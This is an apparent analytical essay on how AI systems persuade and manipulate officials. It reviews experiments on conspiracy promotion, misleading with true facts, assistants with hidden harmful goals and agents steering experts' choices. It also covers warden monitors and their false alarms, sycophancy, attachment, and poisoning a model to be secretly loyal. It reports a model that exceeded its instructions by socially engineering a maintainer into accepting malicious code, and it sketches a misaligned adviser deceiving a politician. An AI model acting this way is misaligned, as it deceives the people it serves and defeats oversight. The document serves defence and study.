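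Extra training had a larger effect. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a persuader model drafted at least twelve replies, and the predictor picked one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024. Beth Barnes had imagined a developer buying 30 million practice conversations. About one five-hundredth of that number was enough for a useful gain, so many attackers could afford the method.

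The models and instructions that persuaded best also tended to produce more errors, although the researchers' automated fact-checker rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. For example, 62% of the claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors were probably a side effect, not a cause of the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

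### Persuading people of things that are false

An honest persuader can find true facts to support either side of most political questions. Conspiracy theories are harder to support this way because they are usually false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. Participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100 before and after an AI argued for or against it.

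In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points when it argued for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o did about as well in both directions. Participants who heard the case for the theory thought the AI made better arguments and gave them more new information, and they trusted AI more afterwards, than those who heard the case against it.

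This fits poorly with Hugo Mercier's view that people are good at checking what they hear. These participants had chosen a subject they had no firm opinion on, and they could not check the AI's evidence during the conversation. An official reading about an unfamiliar bank is in a similar position.

The truth had some advantages. The case against a theory produced more large changes of mind than the case in favour. In the first experiment, 16% of participants who heard the case against moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. People were also more careful in public than in private. After hearing the case against, far fewer were willing to post in support of the theory on social media, whereas the case in favour made little difference to what they would post.

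Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments also helped. The case for the theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while the case against it still lowered belief by 11. In about 15% of conversations, the AI did not promote the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it misled people mostly with true facts, chosen and arranged to suggest a false conclusion. Researchers call this paltering, and the memo that leaves out the bank's losses abroad is an example.

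The result seems to conflict with the finding that invented facts add no persuasive power. The difference is probably that a model arguing about pensions has plenty of true facts to use, while one arguing that the moon landing was faked soon runs out. Similarly, the chair of the failing bank may gain nothing by lying if the bank is basically sound, but will need forged accounts or a very selective version of the truth if it is insolvent.

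Costello and colleagues also allowed newer models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories and argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. Most of these models have since been replaced. The comparison still shows that developers can train a capable model to resist such instructions, although an attacker will choose a model without that training.

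Corrections worked well. Participants who had heard an AI argue for a theory then learned that it had misled them, and talked to a second AI that rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. The official could recover from a deception in the same way if someone exposed it. But the participants received their correction within minutes, and a manipulator who wants a loan can succeed by delaying the correction until after the loan is made.

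### From opinions to actions

The chair needs the official to approve a payment, and changing the official's opinion may not be enough to get that approval. In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured what people did with money. They gave each participant a £1 bonus, and after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, the participant could donate any part of it to Save the Children. In the paper's first version, the AI raised the average gift by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, nearly three times the canvassers' 6.4 pence. In a revised version, the figures are 21.3 and 6.6 pence, a more than threefold difference.

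Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks the paper overstates this result, because gifts of a few pence may be a poor guide to real donations. The canvassers' record supports this objection. Their team had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, while nobody in the experiment could give more than £1. Akbulut and colleagues detected no effect on donations compared with a control group that read one-sided information cards.

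*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The AI had instructions not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them, and conversations averaged about seven minutes.

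The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, from about 21% to about 40%. But the instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, yet it was the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign, raising the share by 16.2 points. An AI that could mix all the methods, including emotional appeals and asking people to plan when they would act, raised it by 23.7 points. The researchers had only 15 conditions to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate link between opinions and actions. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that the best methods for changing opinions are also the best for getting people to act.

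The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, and produced signatures mainly among those who did. So if the official already leans towards lending but keeps putting it off, someone who wants the loan approved may only need to push the official to act.

In the experiments above, the AI had no reason to harm the person it talked to. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that secretly steered people towards harmful options. Its 233 participants faced imaginary choices about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some consulted this assistant, and others consulted one that tried to help them.

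In the financial choices, about 60% of decisions moved to a harmful option after advice from a manipulative assistant, compared with 28% or 36% after advice from a helpful one (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional choices, the rates were about 42% for the manipulative assistant and 13% for the helpful one. Giving the manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics hardly changed the results, so a hidden aim was enough to shift decisions. At least three quarters of participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful, although in the financial choices up to 29% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

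The sample was small and nobody stood to lose money, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the gap between the honest and manipulative assistants is large enough to take seriously. People had asked for the advice, which gave the assistants an advantage that a stranger's email would not have.

### The case that real-world effects are missing

In experiments published in *Nature*, researchers also tested AI persuasion during real elections, randomly assigning people in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and that relevant facts and evidence again persuaded people. Tadepalli (2026) describes the effects in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*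 as several times larger than those of typical political advertisements.

Tadepalli accepts these results but argues that they do not carry over to ordinary life. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use systems that beat the best human persuaders in tests. If the tests measured real-world power, people should be able to point to its effects, and he finds no evidence of them. He thinks this matters for other kinds of AI progress too. Many important tasks are hard to score, and persuasion is one of the few where people can compare a model's test results with what happens in the world.

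Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention or shifting a view they already hold. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods. An AI conversation costs very little to produce, so most of the $48 to $75 is probably the cost of getting voters to take part.

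Linch draws a less sweeping conclusion than Tadepalli. Linch gives real-world impressions more weight than experiments, and so ranks AI below the median professional at persuasion overall, even though AI beats professionals in narrow laboratory tasks. If AI had reached that level, Linch would expect its effects to be more visible, though there are some notable exceptions.

One of the few tests outside a laboratory suggests the opposite. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI-controlled accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. By Linch's account, the AI changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's human users. The same model, GPT-4o, reached only about the 78th percentile when OpenAI used paid raters to judge arguments it wrote in the style of that forum.

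The study had serious ethical faults. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and the AI lied to them about who it was, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash. Linch agrees that it was unethical but thinks the deception makes it more realistic, because a criminal or a hostile state would lie in the same way. University researchers who follow ethics rules may underestimate what a dishonest persuader could do.

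The study is suggestive evidence at best. The false identities may explain much of the AI's persuasiveness, since readers tend to defer to someone who describes a painful experience of their own. The two percentiles also do not measure quite the same thing, because OpenAI's raters judged the quality of arguments while the forum's users reported changes in their own views. Most importantly, people on r/ChangeMyView have asked to hear the other side, so the AI had their attention from the start. Simon thinks persuaders usually lack that attention.

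### Why the effects might be missing

Limited attention explains much of the gap between how well AI persuades in experiments and outside them. Suppose a campaign in a country with 30 million voters gets 2% of them to spend 15 minutes talking to its AI, which would be remarkable. If one conversation in ten changes a vote, the campaign gains 60,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total. That could decide a very close election, but it is too small for an opinion poll to detect. Researchers acknowledge this limitation of their experiments, in which they paid participants to keep talking.

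The effects also fade. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people in their contest, typically ten months after the conversation for the first two experiments. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. The humans' effects had shrunk substantially too.

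Competing messages would shrink the effects further. Participants in the experiments heard one side before giving their answer, whereas voters hear from both sides for months. Kalla and Broockman found that the early effects of human canvassing had mostly disappeared by election day. If two parties use equally good AI systems on the same voters, much of their effect will cancel out, even if each conversation shifts the voter's view.

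Organisations may be slow to adopt the technology. Campaigns plan around elections that are years apart, and the strongest evidence that AI beats professionals dates only from June 2026. If slow adoption is the reason, large effects should appear within a few years, whereas they should stay small if attention is the limit. The next few national elections should help show which explanation is right.

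Finally, people may be using AI to persuade without anyone noticing. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists reports of state-linked groups that use AI to create false identities and get hired by Western companies, of extremist groups that use it to recruit, and of influence campaigns that use it to write in many languages. These reports show that hostile groups use AI, but not that it persuades many people. A few successful manipulations of individuals could easily stay secret, but a large, one-sided shift in public opinion would be harder to hide, because pollsters would see it even if they could not explain it.

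Limited attention and competing messages are probably the main reasons AI has not visibly moved whole populations. Tadepalli's argument is therefore strong evidence against mass persuasion so far, but much weaker evidence about attempts to persuade a few carefully chosen people, which would not show up in opinion polls.

### What one conversation says about months of contact

None of these experiments tested ministers, company heads, or anyone making a decision worth more than a few pounds. Most studied people who had just met their persuader and would never meet them again. Outside experiments, a person who wants a loan may have known the official involved for a year.

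Some of the findings suggest that a principal would be harder to persuade. In the contest with experts, the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). Costello and colleagues found that more educated people were slightly harder to persuade. A principal also has staff to consult and much more at stake than a £1 bonus.

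The limits on persuasion that protect voters protect officials less. An official who must decide on a loan has to pay attention to arguments about the bank, and will read a long letter that most voters would delete. If the decision is due on Friday, it matters little that the letter's effect would fade over several months. Competing messages help only if they reach the official in time, and someone who can influence the staff economist or the morning summaries may be able to keep them away.

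Repeated contact could make a large difference. Suppose each conversation moves the official 10 points towards approving the loan, and 40% of that shift remains a month later. If the effects simply add up, monthly conversations would eventually leave the official about 17 points above the starting position just after each conversation. Weekly conversations, at the same rate of fading, would raise this to nearly 50. The real figures would probably be lower, because the tenth conversation would contain fewer new facts than the first, and the official may grow tired of the subject or suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

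A persuader can also build trust over time, which short conversations between strangers barely measure. AI systems can create addictive relationships, according to a summary of Gausen's talk on AI Security Institute research, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*. A human colleague of an official could combine their own standing with an AI's supply of facts by asking the AI each morning for the best answers to whatever the official said the day before. The contest's organisers prevented human persuaders from pasting in AI-written text, so its results show how people and AI perform separately. A trusted person with live help from an AI might do better than either alone.

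An attacker can also target whoever controls what they want. The UK AI Security Institute reports that during a cybersecurity test in summer 2026, a model went beyond its instructions and used social engineering on a real person, the maintainer of an open-source project, to get malicious code accepted. Because a maintainer decides which code enters a program that other people may rely on, the model needed to persuade only that person.

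The spread of results is a better guide than the average shift of 13 points to how often such an attempt would succeed. In the first conspiracy experiment, 7% of those who heard the case in favour moved at least 40 points towards believing the theory, after one short conversation about something they had been unsure of. An official who started at 50 and moved 40 points would end at 90. This doesn't mean that 7% of officials would approve a bad loan after such a conversation, because losing a reserve fund could end a career, and believing a theory carries no such risk. But with $1 billion at stake, the attempt would still be profitable at a success rate several hundred times lower than 7%.

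## Whether an assistant protects its user or exposes them

An attacker with $1 billion at stake can profit from attempts that nearly always fail, so a protective assistant has to make success much rarer than it already is. Researchers have tested simple versions of such assistants on people, with encouraging results. But an official would trust the assistant and rely on its summaries, so a disloyal or corrupted one could do more damage than any letter from a stranger.

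### Trials of private warnings

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) added a second AI model, which they call a warden, to conversations between people and an AI adviser. The warden reads the conversation but can't see the adviser's private reasoning or block its messages. After each message from the adviser, the warden either stays silent or privately warns the person that the adviser may be steering them and suggests how to respond.

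In their preregistered experiment, 120 people each made four decisions: whom to hire, how much access to their files to give a coding assistant, which business strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. They discussed each decision with an AI. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. In the other two it simply tried to help. One group of participants had a warden in every conversation and the other had none.

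The manipulative adviser succeeded in 65.4% of conversations without a warden and 30.4% with one. Some people would have picked the worse option without being manipulated, so manipulation probably doesn't account for the whole 65.4%. The warden helped most with the investment, where it cut the adviser's success rate by 45 percentage points, and least with hiring, where the 19-point reduction could be due to chance.

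When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one. In the hiring task, the warden often mistook ordinary talk about the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated the honest adviser's interest in the best average return as suspicious, and reinforced the worries of people who were already nervous about the worst case. Some changes were arguably for the better, since people who hesitated to open a whole folder to the coding assistant usually offered it a single file instead.

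Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many advisers are dishonest. The warden prevented about 35 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with a manipulative adviser, and caused about nine in every 100 with an honest one. If both mistakes are equally harmful, a warden is worth having only where at least one adviser in five is manipulative. If only one in 1,000 is, a successful manipulation has to do about 245 times as much harm as a good decision lost to a false alarm for the warden to be worth having. That may be true of the ministry's largest loans but is unlikely to be true of most of the official's work.

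Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations about 14 kinds of decision, with AI models in place of the human participants. Wardens cut manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but also cut honest advisers' success rate by 14.8 percentage points. Manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time when the warden was no more capable than the model it was protecting, and 10.8% when it was as capable as the manipulator. If this holds for people, the ministry would not need an assistant as capable as the attacker's AI. The experiment with people also used a warden that was an older and weaker model than the adviser.

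These numbers call for some caution. Just telling the simulated targets to be sceptical worked better than some of the wardens, though not better than the best ones. No single AI model was a good stand-in for human participants. The manipulators were ordinary models with a hidden instruction, whereas a determined attacker would practise against the warden until something got past it.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed warning. They had 488 Americans ask an AI for advice on a subject such as managing money, and the AI secretly tried to talk them into a harmful belief. After its third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, and from then on they saw small tags on each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the phrase that applied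 the pressure and named the hidden aim it might serve. On a 100-point scale, participants with the warnings moved 3.3 points towards the harmful belief, compared with 15.3 points for those without them.

Before each reply, the manipulative AI wrote down which tactic it was about to use, and this interface displayed that plan, which no real defender would have. The researchers had first tried to detect tactics from the text alone, with poor results. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, two of the researchers scored between 0.35 and 0.49 with each other on 100 replies, and the AI detector scored at most 0.11 with them. The trial therefore shows that accurate warnings work, but not how to produce them. It also can't show how much good advice the warnings would lead people to reject, because every participant had a manipulative adviser.

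People who saw the warnings often pushed back on what the AI said but rarely questioned its motives. About 28% of their messages disputed its claims or reasoning, 24% tried to change how it answered, for instance by asking for other options, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. About 40% showed no resistance. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface with such warnings could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulator. Something similar may have happened in the company phishing trial, where employees who saw a training page after a mistake became more likely to click again.

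Warnings in everyday use are harder to judge. The warnings British banks show during payments may have helped reduce one kind of impersonation scam, but the banks did not assign them at random, so their effect is uncertain.

### When most warnings are false

Half of the advisers in the warden experiment were manipulative, whereas almost everyone who writes to the official is honest. Suppose one message in 1,000 is manipulative, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of honest messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would flag 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of its 5,085 warnings would be right.

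An official who receives 1,000 messages a month would see about 51 warnings, of which on average fewer than one would be correct. Reading them takes time, but the bigger problem is that the official may start to ignore them after the first hundred false alarms. Smith and colleagues point to research showing that people get used to security warnings and stop responding to them. If the official reads only one warning in five, a detector that catches 90% of manipulative messages will protect against only 18% of them.

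Some officials might instead take every warning seriously. If a staff economist's blunt, often hurried messages set off a warning every week, the official might slowly come to distrust the one person who checks the figures, which would help an attacker.

Better detection would solve the problem, but detectors would have to improve greatly. If one message in 1,000 is manipulative, a detector that catches 90% of manipulative messages could flag only about one honest message in 1,100 for half of its warnings to be right. Present systems fall far short of this. In simulations by Wachowiak and colleagues, wardens issued somewhat more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulative advisers as about honest ones. At a ratio of two to one, a warning is right about 67% of the time if half of all advisers are manipulative, but only about 0.2% of the time if one in 1,000 is.

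Checking fewer messages helps much more. Suppose that 20 of the official's 1,000 monthly messages bear on a decision worth more than €50 million, and that the month's one manipulative message is among them because a manipulator has the most to gain there. If the same detector checked only those 20, the official would see about two warnings a month, and nearly half would be right.

| What the assistant does | Warnings a month | Share that are right |
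|---|---|---|
| Checks all 1,000 messages | 51 | Under 2% |
| Checks all 1,000, and warns only if two independent detectors agree | 3.3 | 24% |
| Checks the 20 messages about large decisions, which include all the manipulative ones | 1.9 | 49% |
| Checks the same 20, which include only half of the manipulative ones | 1.4 | 32% |

With two warnings a month, the official can respond properly to each, for example by asking the staff economist to spend a day on the bank's accounts. The second row of the table is harder to achieve than it looks, because two detectors trained on similar examples tend to flag the same honest but emotional emails.

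An assistant that checks only large decisions may miss the start of manipulation, which often comes long before such a decision. For example, a colleague might earn trust with months of accurate news and mention a big loan only in the last message. The assistant would then have to look back over the whole relationship and ask what the colleague stands to gain.

### An adviser who is usually right

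The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people wrongly picture AI persuasion as salesmanship. A salesman has to overcome the listener's distrust, but an AI adviser that has been right for months faces little of it, because believing the adviser has worked out well. When it eventually says something false, it doesn't need to be unusually eloquent to be believed.

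In the essay's scenario, a busy politician's AI reports that a longtime adviser is secretly working against them. The politician once dismissed the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, other evidence arrives. The chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been in the office, a think tank's report criticizes the adviser's record, and constituents write in to demand what the adviser opposed. Much of this evidence also comes from AI systems. When the politician asks for counterarguments, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. The politician may feel very unsure and still follow the source that has been right most often.

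According to the essay, a powerful AI could persuade most people of something "slightly crazy", such as the adviser's disloyalty, but not that one plus one is three. This assumes the AI wants to deceive and outperforms people at every job they can do remotely.

The argument about track records also applies to weaker systems. Suppose an honest assistant is right about 99% of the matters the official can check. A disloyal one is just as accurate on those, and lies only about one large loan that the official can't check. After 1,000 checks, the two have the same record. If the official initially thought there was a one in 50 chance that the assistant was disloyal, that estimate shouldn't change. A long record of correct answers is good evidence that an assistant is competent but almost no evidence that it is loyal, just as paying out a first withdrawal is almost no evidence that a trading platform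 is honest.

The official could check everything the assistant says, but then the assistant would save little time. According to the essay, people who distrust their AI are likely to move more slowly and lose out to people who trust it. Random checks don't help much either. If the assistant lies once, an official who checks 5% of its statements at random has a 5% chance of checking the lie. An official who instead checks every statement behind the largest decisions will check any lie behind them, but can expose it only with a source the assistant doesn't control.

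A commenter on the essay objected that politicians already have advisers like this. Technical experts often exaggerate threats in their field or have political leanings, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little. This has caused problems but hasn't destroyed any democracies. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause about as much trouble, unless events became so confusing that leaders had to defer to their advisers on nearly everything.

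The essay's author replied that human advisers have been tolerable for two reasons that may not last. One adviser could rarely influence many other decision-makers at once, and leaders still mostly judged for themselves whether to believe what they heard. An AI that summarises documents and conversations for everyone in a government would also reach the leader's colleagues and take over some of that judgement. The commenter agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to such capable systems.

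After that exchange, the disagreement is mostly about how capable the AI is. For the systems of 2026, the comparison with human experts seems fair for deliberate deception but is less reassuring about carelessness. Another commenter mentioned that British police had banned Israeli fans from a football match partly because of evidence an AI had made up, including an earlier visit by the team that never took place. The police used what the AI gave them without anyone having to persuade them, and the error came out because outsiders could check it.

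### Experts who follow an agent's lean

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, tested the expectation that experts resist an AI adviser better than most people. The 50 participants were specialists in working out cause and effect from data. Each spent about an hour using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service raised the farms' productivity and then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it.

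The analysis involved four choices on which competent people could disagree, such as whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar spent. Without the participants' knowledge, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

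The experts matched the coin flip 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. An option's chance of being chosen rose by 72 percentage points when the agent favoured it. Many participants had no opinion before the agent gave one, but that explains only part of the effect. Those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

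A separate coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent would favour, but its effect was smaller and could be due to chance. The four flips for the earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone who can steer the steps of an analysis can apparently steer much of the result.

The participants' accounts gave little sign of this. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. KIberblick adds that nobody suspected the agent had an assigned position, and that people who always followed the agent were as confident as everyone else.

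Following the agent may still have been sensible. Both options were defensible, and the agent did much of the work well. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it, and median times of 65 and 90 minutes respectively. The comparison is weak because only 11 people worked without the agent and the researchers did not assign them at random. Still, an official who refuses all help will also make mistakes.

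A manipulator may need only to choose among defensible options. An assistant trying to get the failing bank its loan could suggest measuring the bank's health over five years instead of one, comparing it with weaker banks, and leaving out a subsidiary that is about to be sold. Each suggestion is reasonable, but together they might turn a refusal into an approval. A reviewer checking for errors would find none. Telling the assistant to be accurate would not prevent this, because an AI instructed to be truthful still misled people about conspiracy theories by arranging true facts.

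The trial had other limits. It used one task with invented data, and nothing serious depended on the answer. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The agent was also told to take a side. But ordinary agents have leanings too. An agent without such instructions picked the same five options in 91% of test runs.

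That consistency weakens shared approval. Suppose two officials must both sign, and each consults the same AI separately. If each follows the AI's leaning on a judgement call 86% of the time, both will follow it about 74% of the time, even if they never speak to each other. The second signature is then mostly not the independent opinion it appears to be.

Neither expertise, education nor distrust of AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Qianou Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful picture of experts. Twenty professionals used the same AI agent to do a data-science test that a large American company uses for hiring. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work. The sample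 is tiny, but the two results fit together, because knowledge helps people catch a wrong answer but helps much less when the AI picks one of several acceptable answers.

Some remedies take little effort. The agent could ask for the user's view before giving its own, or make the best case for each option. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) suggests standing instructions that make the agent state each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. The official could also write down a provisional answer before opening the morning summary. These ideas follow from the finding that the agent usually spoke first, but the trial included none of them.

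### Attachment and flattery

An assistant that someone uses every day can also become hard to give up. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes the AI Security Institute's four-week study of about 2,000 British adults. The researchers adjusted an AI model's internal workings to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and could vary the strength of either tendency.

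Relationship-seeking AI increased every measure of attachment, most of all when it sought a relationship only moderately. People's distress at the idea of losing the AI rose by about 1.9 points a week under every setting, and faster when the AI sought a relationship. But their sense of being understood by the AI and connected to it fell by 1.7 points a week. Over the month, distress rose by nearly eight points and connection fell by seven. Gausen, who presented the Institute's research, similarly describes people who wanted more of the AI's company while enjoying it less.

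These changes are modest, and the participants were not ministers, who have staff to talk to. But the changes suggest that people's desire to keep using an assistant is a poor measure of how much good it does them. An official who begins to suspect the assistant may also be slow to replace it. People in all the groups disclosed a lot about themselves, which would be useful to anyone who obtained the records.

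Developers can make this worse without meaning to. Smith and colleagues note that training a model on people's preferences may reward it for agreeing with them. Telling users what they want to hear is called sycophancy. IBTimes UK's *She Trusted ChatGPT's Take on Him Over Her Friends* (2026) reports research on people who ask ChatGPT about their relationships. They usually describe only their own side, and the chatbot's tendency to affirm it may leave them more certain than they should be.

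Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found rare but measurable cases in which the AI undermined people's ability to decide for themselves. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, the people affected at first rated those conversations positively. Developers who trained the model on such ratings would teach it to undermine users more often.

A sycophantic assistant would fail the official when they most need it, because it would have to tell them something very unwelcome, such as that a friendly colleague is using them or that a decision they are proud of rests on forged accounts. It would also help an attacker, even if nobody had tampered with it. If the bank's chair can get the official to lean slightly towards lending, an assistant that agrees with whatever the official already thinks will strengthen that leaning every morning.

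### Who pays, who checks and who can tamper

Whether an assistant reduces the danger or adds to it depends heavily on what its developer rewards it for. In an experiment published in a scientific journal in September 2026, Sabour and colleagues scored secretly harmful advisers on what their users chose. An adviser earned 100 points if the user chose the hidden target, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the best one, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). A sales commission works in much the same way, and so would a fee from an advertiser.

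Users are badly placed to notice that an assistant is harmful. In the financial decisions, 97.5% of people called the neutral adviser helpful, and 86.8% and 78.9% said the same of the two harmful ones. Suppose the official thinks an assistant is equally likely to be honest or harmful, and then hears that a colleague found it helpful. The chance that it is honest rises only from 50% to about 53% or 55%, depending on which harmful adviser is the alternative, so satisfaction surveys would be almost useless as a test of loyalty.

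The investment task in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment was a case of paid advice. The manipulative AI was a broker that pushed a high-fee fund, and the warden helped most in this task. Commissions may be relatively easy to guard against, because anyone can ask what the adviser earns from each option. A conflict of interest is harder to see when a developer just wants users to come back.

A richer party can also buy a more capable assistant. In a trial market that Anthropic ran, Claude agents haggled over goods on behalf of volunteers who each had $100 to spend. Some volunteers had a weaker model than others without knowing it. The stronger models got better deals, and the people with weaker models did not notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. If the failing bank negotiates with a better model than the ministry's, the ministry's assistant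 may be perfectly loyal and still accept a bad agreement and report it as a good one.

A second assistant can catch some of this if it comes from a different developer, earns nothing from the decision and reads the original documents. If it reads only the first assistant's summaries, it will miss whatever they leave out. The warden results suggest that it can be a cheaper and weaker model, at least against manipulators that have not practised on it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* is more doubtful that a second AI would help, because that AI must both want to expose a lie and be able to see it. The paper also considers what politicians would do when two AIs they trust disagree. Some would freeze, and others would pick a favourite or dismiss the dispute as a glitch. The ministry could decide in advance that any disagreement about a large loan goes to the staff economist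 and delays the payment by a day.

The warden also needs watching, because participants would have been ready to listen to a dishonest one. After four short conversations, they rated their trust in it at an average of 3.9 out of 5, though most had little experience of such systems.

Tampering could undo every other precaution. According to the essay, foreign states might corrupt a developer's training data to make a model secretly loyal to them, and developers struggle to remove such loyalties. Spending $10 million to corrupt a model that advises 100 officials would cost an attacker $100,000 per official, the same as a single ordinary attempt in the earlier example. The attacker's messages would then come from a source the officials consult every day. The essay advises governments not to give AI systems large shared memories, which would let copies of one model coordinate what they tell different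 people.

A widely used model does give defenders more chances to notice something odd, and one exposed lie would put all 100 officials on guard. An attacker would therefore use a corrupted model sparingly. The ministry should test its assistant with invented loan files for which the right answer is known, because that would reveal a general bias towards lending, but a model corrupted to mislead officials about only one bank, in only one week, would pass.
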